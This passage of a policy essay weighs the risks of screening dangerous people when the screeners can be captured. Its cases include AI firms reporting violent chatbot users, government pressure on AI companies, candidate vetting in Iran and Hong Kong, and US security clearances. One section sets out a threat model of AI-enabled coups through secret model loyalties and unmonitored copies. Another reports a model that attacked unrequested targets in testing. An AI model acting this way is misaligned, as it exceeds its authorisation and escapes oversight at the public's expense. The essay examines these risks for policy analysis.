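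British Columbia has sued as well, to recover the cost of the emergency response and a new school. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* notes that OpenAI's privacy terms allowed but did not require it to share the user's details with the authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that the provincial premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

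The *Tarasoff* ruling on therapists fits AI companies better than it fits the debate over diagnosing Donald Trump, because an AI company may know of a plan that neither the victim nor the police have heard about. In spring 2026 a Florida financial analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said the analyst did not own the guns he had claimed to have (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The analyst had also sent his former girlfriend threatening messages, which the police could compare with the chats.

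But a therapist knows her patients and sees perhaps a few dozen, while an AI company searches millions of strangers' conversations. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) adds that people who fear being reported may stop confiding violent thoughts, including people who could have been talked out of them. It also notes that American law lets a company disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific standard for when it should.

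OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It no longer requires a user to mention a target, a weapon and a time before it reports him, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report the account it banned in June 2025. Eight people died because the company did not report a threat, and loosening the criteria is a reasonable response to that terrible mistake. But nobody publishes a count of the harmless users whom the police visit after a report, so hardly anyone will press the company to report fewer people, while politicians and lawyers will keep pressing it to report more.

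The Canadian government did so at once. The justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reconsider whether to send the national police each message it had flagged in the past year. In the invented example, a year of flags would include more than 60 million on innocent users. Solomon was looking for potential murderers, but a less scrupulous minister could ask for the same records to look for other people, such as political opponents.

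In April Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, so somebody outside the company can at least read the criteria (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to "act responsibly" and to have protocols for conversations about violence (paNOW, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told Parliament in November that some of the bill's definitions of harmful content could cover peaceful speech that is merely "unpopular, polarized, or political". CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026) also reports the association's warning that platforms would suppress lawful posts to avoid fines, since the bill does not forbid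 suppressing too much.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes limits OpenAI added on 30 October to what ChatGPT will explain about past mass attacks. These apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so historians and reporters will lose some useful answers, but the company does not have to guess which of the people asking is dangerous.

### Governments that pressure AI companies

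In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and Anthropic sued.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. Lin considered this inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". The officials' conduct suggested that they did not believe the label, as in the Soviet cases where hospital stays matched prison sentences.

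The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. But a government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy from someone else. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

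Anthropic remained labeled a supply chain risk after it won in court, because the Pentagon had made a second designation under another law. After the ruling, a senior Pentagon official insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported.

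In China, the government defines what counts as misuse of AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must warn the user or limit or cut off their access, keep the records and report them. Under official guidance from 2024, providers should test their models on questions the models ought to refuse and make sure they refuse at least 95% of them. Chinese courts have long treated dissent as incitement to subversion, and in 2009 the writer Liu Xiaobo was sentenced to 11 years in prison on that charge.

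A Chinese provider can enforce these rules with much the same tools that OpenAI uses to find violent users: a classifier, reviewers, bans and a channel to the police. To make such a system catch dissidents instead, a government mainly has to change the definition of a dangerous user. OpenAI's current standard, a risk of harm to other people, protects ordinary critics of a government as long as the company keeps it.

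American officials have also put pressure on AI companies over the political slant of their models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. The same month Missouri's attorney general demanded that four technology companies explain why chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism.

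The order is much milder than the Chinese rules. It covers only what the government buys, and a government may reasonably refuse to buy a model that produces propaganda. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all its customers to keep a federal contract. The same officials could press the company to change its classifiers. If it agreed to treat "anti-capitalism" as a warning sign, as Trump's 2025 memorandum on political violence does, its software would flag millions of people for a lawful opinion.

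### Coups and restricted access

Most of these safeguards protect a company and the public from its customers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about the people in charge. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

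Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could build AI systems that are openly loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that would remain after the army or the civil service adopted it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup, such as planning, weapons design and hacking.

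Misuse monitoring does little against any of these. A customer who asks a chatbot for help blackmailing judges may set off a classifier, but the managers who control the classifier can run a copy of the model without it. The three researchers therefore want models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the company's own leaders and the government. They also want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several independent groups to share access to the strongest systems.

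The argument is a forecast, since no AI system can yet replace an army. But it supports part of Anthropic's position, because mass surveillance would greatly help a president who wanted to stay in power illegally. It is also a reason not to let Anthropic settle the matter alone, because the managers of an AI company are a small group with privileged access to a powerful system, and their good intentions are no easier to verify than a politician's.

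Restricted access makes this problem worse. In September 2026 OpenAI classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. According to an Axios report that month, only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to admit more users through a programme called Daybreak. If a captured security agency were among those users, it could use the full version to search the opposition's computers for weaknesses, while the opposition's technicians would have to defend those computers with the public version.

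Opening the full version to everyone would give it to malevolent people too, including all 1,200 dangerous users in the invented example. Defenders have to close every weakness, because an attacker needs to find only one. If a company instead lets people download a model and run it on their own computers, it cannot take the model back from someone who turns out to be dangerous. The full version may be risky even when honest people use it. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and in 29% of simulated runs the model attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack.

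With a model like Astra, the danger of open access seems more immediate than the danger of a coup, so OpenAI was right to hold the cyber functions back. Refusing everyone the same hacking tools also has an advantage over a test of character, because the company does not need to know who is malevolent. But it does have to judge people when it grants exceptions. An opposition party or an investigative newspaper has at least as much reason to fear hackers as a ministry does, but a company that depends on government contracts has more reason to give the ministry access.

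## Whether screening leaders hands power to the screeners

An AI company that decides who may use its hacking tools has a power that many governments would like to control. A panel that decides who may run for president would have a far more valuable one. Critics can turn this into an argument against screening leaders at all:

1. Anyone who wants to rule can gain as much from barring strong rivals as from winning votes.
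2. People with strong dark traits tend to crave power and have few scruples about how they get it, so they will try harder than others to control the test.
3. Whoever controls the test can pass himself and fail his rivals.
4. A test meant to keep malevolent people out of office may therefore help one of them get in.

In this general form, the argument would also count against courts and electoral commissions. Parties have reason to want control of those too, yet many democracies have kept them out of any one party's control for decades. But a panel that judges character has more freedom than a criminal court, which has to base its verdict on something the defendant did. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell when the panel's members were lying than when an electoral commission was, because observers can recount ballots.

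### Candidate vetting in Iran and Hong Kong

Iran's constitution requires a president to be trustworthy and pious, to have a good record, and to believe in the principles of the Islamic Republic. The Guardian Council, a body of six clerics and six lawyers, decides which applicants meet these conditions. The supreme leader appoints the clerics. The head of the judiciary, whom the supreme leader also appoints, nominates the lawyers, and parliament elects them.

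| Presidential election | Applicants | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 686 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 2017 | 1,636 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 2021 | 592 | 7 | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |

The low percentages exaggerate the council's severity, because many applicants had no political experience and no hope of winning. The names of the people it barred are better evidence. In 2013 they included Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, and in 2021 Ali Larijani, who had been speaker of parliament for 12 years. Ebrahim Raisi, who won in 2021, was then head of the judiciary, the official who nominates the council's lawyers. The council also barred Masoud Pezeshkian in 2021 but approved him in 2024, when he won. His piety had probably not changed much, and many observers thought the authorities wanted a reformist on the ballot to raise a very low turnout.

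The council also vets candidates for the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader and can dismiss him. The leader's appointees therefore help decide who may choose his successor. In January 2024 the council barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the assembly for more than twenty years, from running again.

War has since delayed several votes. Kurdistan24's *سێ هەڵبژاردن لە ئێران دواخران* (2026) reports that in April the authorities postponed local elections and by-elections for parliament and the assembly. In ILNA's *انتخابات ۶۰ روز پس از اعلام رسمی پایان جنگ برگزار می شود*, the council's spokesman says it has already vetted the by-election candidates and handled their complaints, although the vote will not be held until 60 days after the war officially ends.

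In Hong Kong, the Chinese government rewrote the election rules in 2021 so that only "patriots" could govern. A committee appointed by the city's chief executive now reviews every candidate. It relies on advice from a national security committee, and candidates cannot go to court to challenge a rejection based on that advice. The review committee approved 153 of the 154 people who applied to run for the legislature in 2021, and all 161 in 2025.

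A gatekeeper rarely has to reject anyone if its opponents know that applying is useless or dangerous, which helps explain why Hong Kong looks far more lenient than Iran by these percentages. Hong Kong's candidates also needed nominations from a body that Beijing's supporters dominate, and many opposition politicians were in jail or abroad. The Democratic Party, long the largest opposition party, fielded nobody in 2021. Turnout fell to 30%, from 58% in 2016. John Lee, who chaired the review committee in 2021, became chief executive the next year in an election with no other candidate.

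Rulers designed both systems to exclude their opponents, so the two cases show how much harm politically controlled screeners can do, but provide little evidence of how often honest screeners come under political control.

### American security clearances

Security clearances are better evidence on that point, because the American government created them for a legitimate purpose and both parties have run the system. Althaus and Baumann compare the role of a malevolence test in hiring to that of a clearance.

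In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower ordered agencies to consider "sexual perversion" when judging whether an employee was a security risk. Officials argued that foreign spies could blackmail homosexuals. The main example of such blackmail that Senate investigators had found in 1950 was an Austrian intelligence officer from before the First World War. The ban created much of the danger, since an employee who was exposed would lose his job. Thousands of people were dismissed or resigned.

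Many officials probably believed the stated reason, and the psychiatric profession supported them. The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, published in 1952, placed homosexuality under "sociopathic personality disturbance". An honest panel that used the manual to keep sociopaths out of government would have excluded gay people, whatever their character. In 1995, a presidential order forbade agencies to refuse clearances because of sexual orientation.

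Correcting such mistakes is hard because courts mostly stay out of clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board reviewing the dismissal of a federal employee could not examine the reasons for denying him a clearance. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes how a federal appeals court extended this principle in 2022. The CIA had stopped processing Nathan Mowery for a post after a psychological evaluation of his reliability, trustworthiness and judgement. He alleged religious discrimination, but the court said it could not examine the evaluation, even though the CIA had not formally denied him a clearance. If officials added a test of dark traits to the clearance process, a court could also refuse to examine its results.

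Kelli-Ann Reilly, an FBI financial analyst for 26 years, lost a lawsuit on the same principle. She alleged that the bureau had revoked her clearance to punish her political opinions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. According to her complaint, she told her supervisor that the 2020 presidential election had involved irregularities and that the courts might lawfully overturn it. The FBI suspended her clearance within a month. Investigators asked her about the election, masks and the origin of Covid-19, called her "delusional", and revoked the clearance in June 2021. The FBI denies any political motive. In June 2026 Judge Kyle Dudek called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but dismissed the case without deciding whether they were true, because under precedent in his region he had no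 power to hear it.

President Trump has used clearances against his critics much more openly. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that in March 2025 the White House announced revocations for nearly 20 people, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. The director of national intelligence named 37 more that August. A year later the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and critic of Trump, for allegedly disclosing secrets about Air Force One, which he denies. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, says that the Pentagon has not said which secrets and gave notice only in a social media post. Normally the government must give its reasons in writing and let the person respond.

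Trump also ordered security clearances suspended at law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders ended government contracts and barred the firms' staff from federal buildings as well. The Texas Lawbook quotes the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, as saying that one attorney at Perkins Coie had received a clearance in February 2025 after exhaustive individual vetting. Weeks later the government suspended it along with everyone else's at the firm. The threat of exclusion was itself useful to the administration, since other large firms avoided such orders by promising a combined total of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work for causes it supports, according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026).

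The four firms that sued won in the lower courts, as did Zaid, whose clearance Trump had revoked. The government restored Zaid's access in January 2026 but also appealed the ruling. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that his lawyer told the appeal judges Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal.

At the hearing in May, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would happen if a Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Abhishek Kambli, for the government, answered that courts could not review this either, and that the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he said the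 same of a revocation for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe. Clement agreed that a president could deny clearances to supporters of Hezbollah. Judge Neomi Rao thought judges had no way to decide which groups a president may distrust, which is a serious point in the government's favor. The court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when Clement speculated about what might follow a divided decision (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

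About four million Americans have security clearances, and most clearance decisions have nothing to do with politics. The ordinary system kept working while the president bypassed it for a small number of people. That doesn't offer much reassurance about a system that screens leaders, because removing a few rivals is enough to decide an election.

### When screening is worth the risk

Suppose that honest screening brings a benefit B compared with no screening, that captured screening does harm C, and that q is the probability of capture. The expected value of screening is

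(1 − q) × B − q × C,

which is positive only when

q < B / (B + C).

If a captured test does nine times as much harm as an honest one does good, screening is expected to do more good than harm only when the chance of capture is below 10%.

B depends on how often a malevolent person would otherwise win, how much damage he would do, and how likely the test is to catch him. It is smaller where courts and parliament would restrain him anyway.

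C should include only the harm that the test adds. A dictator who controls the courts can jail his rivals without the test. A captured test is probably most harmful where a ruthless leader has won an election but still faces independent judges and a free press, because it gives him a legal way to remove his challengers.

The chance of capture depends mainly on who appoints the examiners and whether anyone can check their work, and it grows over time. If a faction has a 2% chance of capturing the test each year and keeps control once it has it, the chance that it controls the test is 9.6% after five years and 11.4% after six. If C is nine times B, a screening law that was worth passing would from then on do more expected harm than good each year.

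The average risk of capture can also be misleading. Suppose that 10 of every 100 elections involve a malevolent contender with a real chance of power, and that he or his allies capture the test in 30% of those elections. In the other 90, the chance of capture is 2%. The average is 4.8%, which looks safe. But if nearly all the benefit and harm of screening arises in the ten dangerous elections, the rate that matters is 30%, which is three times the limit. Ten years of honest screening without such a contender would therefore be weak evidence that the test would resist capture by one.

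### The case for an objective arbiter

In the model, doing without a test also has a drawback, because it gives up B. Althaus and Baumann write that many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin of being malevolent before they had full power, but that this was not common knowledge. An accuser without objective evidence could be dismissed as a slanderer and might suffer reprisals. Experienced politicians also misjudged these men. Winston Churchill said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he himself did not think he was wrong about Stalin. A valid test that most people trusted might have warned everyone at once. Althaus and Baumann compare such a test to the experiments that settle scientific disputes.

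Experiments settle disputes when sceptics can repeat them and get the same result, and a screening test would need to be repeatable in the same way. If examiners chosen by rival parties could each test a candidate and reliably reach the same score, a minister would gain little by controlling one panel, since the others would expose him. This would be a good answer to the gatekeeper argument, but no existing test is close to that reliable. In Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment, experts gave the same offenders different psychopathy scores depending on which side they thought had hired them.

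Althaus and Baumann also mention, in a footnote, that leaders chosen by lot would be malevolent only as often as the general population. If the hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity were applied honestly to 1,000 candidates, 100 of them malevolent, it would pass 865 people, of whom 10 (1.2%) would be malevolent. A lottery in a population where 1% are malevolent would do slightly better without examining anybody. It would also replace elections and remove any selection for competence, so few people would want it for a presidency, but it might suit a citizens' panel that oversees a powerful official.

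### Vetoes, published results and voluntary tests

A test need not bar anyone. An independent body could publish candidates' results and let voters decide, or candidates could choose whether to be tested. Both options would do less good than a binding veto if the examiners were honest, and less harm if they were not. With invented numbers for the benefit and harm, the break-even formula gives:

| Use of the test | Benefit if honest | Harm if captured | Pays while the chance of capture is below |
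|---|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Published result | 0.4 | 1.2 | 25% |
| Voluntary test | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |

At a 15% chance of capture, the veto would have an expected value of −0.5, the published result 0.16 and the voluntary test 0.14. The exact figures are meaningless, but the order is plausible. Voters who hear the candidate's reply can ignore a false result, but they can't vote for someone a veto has kept off the ballot.

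Publishing scores could backfire, because some voters want a ruthless leader, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, and would take a high score as a recommendation. Supporters of a veto can argue that a country needs one most in this situation, but officials would then have to bar the candidate most voters preferred, and his supporters would reasonably suspect a rigged election. Where the government controls the media, a published label could also do nearly as much damage as a ban.

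Voluntary testing leaves candidates in control, which lets them cheat in a different way. A malevolent politician whom the hypothetical test catches 90% of the time could take it privately five times and publish only a favourable result. If the errors were independent, he would have a 41% chance of passing at least once. Voluntary tests can also become hard to refuse, because once several candidates publish good results, voters may take a rival's silence as a confession. But Trump won in 2016 despite declining to release his tax returns, which American presidential candidates had routinely released for decades.

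A binding veto is very hard to justify with today's tests. Publication or voluntary testing might be worth trying, provided the examiners also published their evidence and error rates.

### Genetic selection

A wrong veto can be at least partly undone. The Guardian Council barred Pezeshkian from running for president, but Iranian voters elected him three years later. Embryo selection against dark traits could not be undone in this way, because nobody could later restore the people whom a captured programme had prevented from being born.

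Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement, but they argue that if it happens anyway, selecting against malevolent traits would be important, especially if the technology also produces extraordinarily intelligent people who are likely to gain power. They would target extreme cases, for example by rejecting embryos whose genetic scores for dark traits are above the 99th percentile. This would hardly change the average level of these traits, and they warn against large shifts because moderate amounts of some dark traits may be useful.

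Genetic scores still predict personality only weakly. Suppose that a future score had a correlation of 0.3 with a person's level of dark traits, and that both followed bell curves. If parents discarded the embryos in the top 1% by score, only about 6% of those embryos would have grown into people in the top 1% for the traits. Parents would have discarded the other 94% for a tendency that would never have become that extreme. They could not discover the mistake, because no one can observe what kind of person a discarded embryo would have become.

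The same ignorance would protect a regime that bred out rebelliousness by labelling it "antisocial tendencies", the scenario Althaus and Baumann fear. Researchers would build the score from records of people labelled antisocial, so the regime could change what it measured by adding dissidents to those records. The effect would appear only when the children grew up, perhaps twenty or thirty years later, and by then fewer people might be inclined to object. In the model's terms, capture would be hard to detect and C could last for generations.

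American states have already used labels of this kind to decide who should have children. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had called "feeble-minded". School records later showed she had been an ordinary pupil. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under such laws during the twentieth century.

Althaus and Baumann think it is premature to publicly advocate genetic selection against malevolence, though they suggest it might be valuable to persuade sperm banks to measure donors' dark traits and show the results to women choosing a donor. Leaving the choice to individual women would be much safer than giving it to a ministry, but a later government could make the test compulsory and write its own definition of a dark trait.

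## Institutional designs that resist partisan abuse

A later majority can change any law, but legislators can make a measure harder to use against political opponents by the way they define its target, choose who decides, regulate the hearing, limit the penalty and arrange for review. Governments have tried most of the known designs, some in ancient Athens.

### Judging conduct instead of character

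A biased definition does less damage if the law judges people by their actions. A rule might bar from office anyone convicted of ordering illegal violence. Under such a rule, the panel that excluded Marta Lind would have had to name a forbidden act, and closing a hospital to balance a budget would not have qualified.

Such a rule misses people who have not yet done anything, including the self-controlled manipulators whom Althaus and Baumann fear most. A dishonest government can also invent an offence, and Yakov Vorontsov says that the Kazakh police did this by planting drugs in his home. But outsiders can check a claim about an act more easily than a claim about character, such as callousness, because a witness can testify that the accused was in another city at the time.

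When officials must judge someone's mind, the law can bar them from using political belief as evidence. The UN General Assembly's *Principles for the Protection of Persons with Mental Illnesses* (1991) require psychiatrists to follow internationally accepted medical standards and forbid diagnoses based on political status. Disagreement with a community's political values or religious beliefs may never be "a determining factor" in a diagnosis. An examiner can evade this wording by citing a patient's zeal for reform and claiming that something else decided the diagnosis. A general clause also lets governments limit the rights in the document to protect public order or morals. MDWiki's *Principles for the Protection of Persons with Mental Illness* notes that the document is not legally binding. Because malevolence is not a mental illness, a law that screens for it would need its own ban on political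 evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights set a binding rule for European states in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979). In 1968 Frits Winterwerp, who had apparently suffered brain damage in an accident, stole documents from a registry office, and the police later found him naked in his cell. The mayor sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Courts renewed his detention year after year without hearing him or telling him of their orders.

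The European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not detain people simply because their views or behaviour differ from the norms of their society. Except in emergencies, the authorities must use objective medical evidence to show reliably that a person has a true mental disorder. The disorder must be serious enough to justify confinement, and the authorities may hold the person only while it lasts. Because a disorder can pass, a court must be available to review the case at reasonable intervals. The court accepted that Winterwerp was ill and that his detention was lawful, but found that he had not had a proper review. The Council of Europe's *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* credits the case with leading to reforms.

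The test still has a gap, because a court can find that someone has a disorder no psychiatrist has identified. In *Constancia v The Netherlands* (2015), a man prosecuted over the death of a primary-school pupil had refused every psychiatric examination. Dutch courts found him severely disturbed without a precise diagnosis and ordered that he be detained after serving a 12-year prison sentence. The European Court declared his complaint about this inadmissible. If it had required a diagnosis, dangerous offenders could have avoided detention by refusing to be examined.

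### Militant democracy

The political scientist Karl Loewenstein, who had left Nazi Germany, made the classic case for acting against enemies of democracy before they win. In two 1937 articles titled "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights", he described fascism as a technique for taking power more than a set of ideas. Fascists used free speech and elections to destroy the system that guaranteed both, and he thought democracies that tolerated this on principle were helping to destroy themselves. He surveyed European laws against party militias, political uniforms and subversive parties, and wanted democracies to use such laws even if they had to restrict basic rights for a time.

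The main objection is that these measures remain available to later governments. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, repeatedly used his emergency powers to defend the republic. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the parliament building, Hitler's government had President Hindenburg use the same powers to suspend freedom of speech, the press and assembly. The police then arrested thousands of communists.

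An aspiring dictator saves time, and looks more law-abiding, if the power he needs already exists. This holds even if, as Loewenstein's defenders can reply, Hitler would have found another way in 1933 and the republic had used its powers too timidly against the far right.

### Germany's constitutional court and party bans

West Germany kept the power to ban political parties in 1949 but took the final decision away from the government. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings for the prohibition of a political party*, only the federal government and the two chambers of parliament may apply for a ban, and only the court can impose one. A ban requires a two-thirds majority, or six of the eight judges on the responsible panel. Each chamber elects half of the judges, also by a two-thirds majority, and judges serve for at most 12 years, according to the court.

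Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, and has banned no party since. Although the court was independent, it used a broad definition of an unconstitutional party against the Communists, who had won 2.2% of the vote in the previous federal election. The judges held that they could ban a party even if it had no foreseeable chance of success.

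An attempt to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) collapsed in 2003, mainly because informants for the intelligence services held senior positions in the party (Theil, 2017, *A vote of confidence for the German democratic order*). Three of the seven judges who heard the case considered this fatal, which was enough to stop it because continuing required a two-thirds majority.

A second case led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, which calls a party ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". The judges ruled that during the proceedings the state may not keep informants in the party's leadership or spy on its legal strategy. It also may not base its case mainly on material that informants helped to write. Without such rules, a government could plant agents in a party to produce the extremism it wanted to punish.

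In *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the NPD, although the judges agreed unanimously that the party wanted to replace democracy with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working systematically towards this. The court held that a ban may not target views alone. The party must actively fight the constitutional order, and there must be "specific and weighty indications" that it could succeed. With this test, the court expressly abandoned its looser standard of 1956. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, so the court saw too little chance of it succeeding to justify a ban.

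The new standard protects weak parties, but it delays a ban until a party is strong, when a ban would deprive far more voters of their choice. The court's protection covers only parties. According to *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*, interior ministers can ban other associations themselves. In 1994 the court ruled that a small neo-Nazi group called the FAP was not a party, and the interior minister banned it a few months later.

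### The debate over banning the AfD

Germany is now debating a ban on a much larger party, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). The AfD polled at about 29%, against 20% for the chancellor's Christian Democrats, according to Știrile ProTV's *Instanța din Bavaria a decis că AfD poate fi supravegheată*. The federal domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation in May 2025, and the party sued.

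In February 2026 a court in Cologne provisionally stopped the agency from using this label. dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026) reports that the judges were sufficiently certain that efforts against the constitutional order existed within the party, but did not think these defined the party as a whole. The full hearing starts on 10 March 2027. Meanwhile, a Munich court allowed Bavaria's intelligence agency to monitor the party. These split rulings are some evidence that the government does not dictate the judgments.

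In June the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal campaign group, published a privately funded opinion that rated the chances of banning the AfD as good. According to news.at's *Gutachten*, the opinion found that no group in the AfD still publicly opposes the party's radicals, and that the party aims to strip foreigners, Muslims and Germans with immigrant backgrounds of much of their legal standing. The opinion also lists politically motivated prosecution among the party's aims. By November more than a million people had signed a petition to have a ban examined, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot* (2026). The conservative interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, would rather defeat the AfD by governing well.

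The NPD escaped a ban because it was too weak to achieve its aims. The AfD is large enough to succeed, so that reasoning probably would not protect it, and a case would depend mainly on what the party wants and does. Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026) reports that the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application for a ban in 2027. But Brandenburg's conservative interior minister says that even the first step is missing while the extremist label remains unconfirmed.

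Events in the state of Saxony-Anhalt may test the design sooner. The AfD's Ulrich Siegmund was due to stand for election as its premier on 8 December 2026. If he won, his party would control the interior ministry, and with it the police and the intelligence agency that watches extremists. AfD members already sit on the body that oversees this agency, according to taz's *Eine AfD-Regierung?*

Other politicians have prepared for this. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) reports that the interior ministers gave up their unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now outvote the rest. The federal parliament also passed a bill allowing limits on intelligence cooperation with a state if there is evidence that cooperation would seriously harm overriding security interests. Both steps are in Loewenstein's spirit and are open to the usual objection. If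 the AfD ever ran the federal interior ministry, it could try to use the intelligence clause against a state governed by Social Democrats.

The election of the court's judges is another weak point. In December 2024 parliament wrote the court's basic structure into the constitution but left the two-thirds rule for electing judges in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can change.

### Supermajorities and random panels

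The United States can remove an unfit president from power without a diagnosis. Under section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job. The vice-president takes over immediately. If the president replies that he is able, he gets his powers back unless they repeat their declaration within four days. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, and the president returns unless two-thirds of each house vote against him. Congress could give the cabinet's role to another body, such as a medical commission, but the vice-president would still have to agree.

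A party with 55% of the seats in a chamber could remove an opponent by itself under simple majority rule, but a two-thirds rule would force it to persuade about 26% of the other members. The same rule also protects a dangerous president, who can keep power with the support of only a little more than a third of one house. No vice-president has ever used section 4 of the 25th Amendment. After Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol in January 2021, the House of Representatives asked Mike Pence to invoke it, and he refused. Cabinet members owe their jobs to the president, so the procedure is much better suited to a president in a coma than to a malevolent one.

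Choosing examiners by lot is another way to keep one faction from packing a panel. Suppose a minister can count on 30% of a country's qualified examiners. If he appoints a panel of nine, he can choose nine supporters. In a random draw from a large pool, his supporters would form a majority about 10% of the time. If a finding needed six votes, they could decide it alone only about 2.5% of the time. But if he controls who counts as qualified and raises his share of the pool to 60%, they could decide such a finding alone about 48% of the time.

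Athenian courts drew their jurors by lot. In the fourth century BC, officials assigned them to cases only on the morning of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. Randomly chosen panels still share the prejudices of the people they come from. In 399 BC, an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young.

### Experts, proof and appeals

The UN General Assembly also described what a fair hearing on someone's mental state should include. The patient can choose a lawyer, whom the state pays if necessary, and can normally see the records. He can attend the hearing and present a report by his own expert. An independent body decides and gives written reasons, and he can appeal to a higher court. Pyotr Grigorenko had almost none of these rights when a Soviet court committed him without letting him attend or testify.

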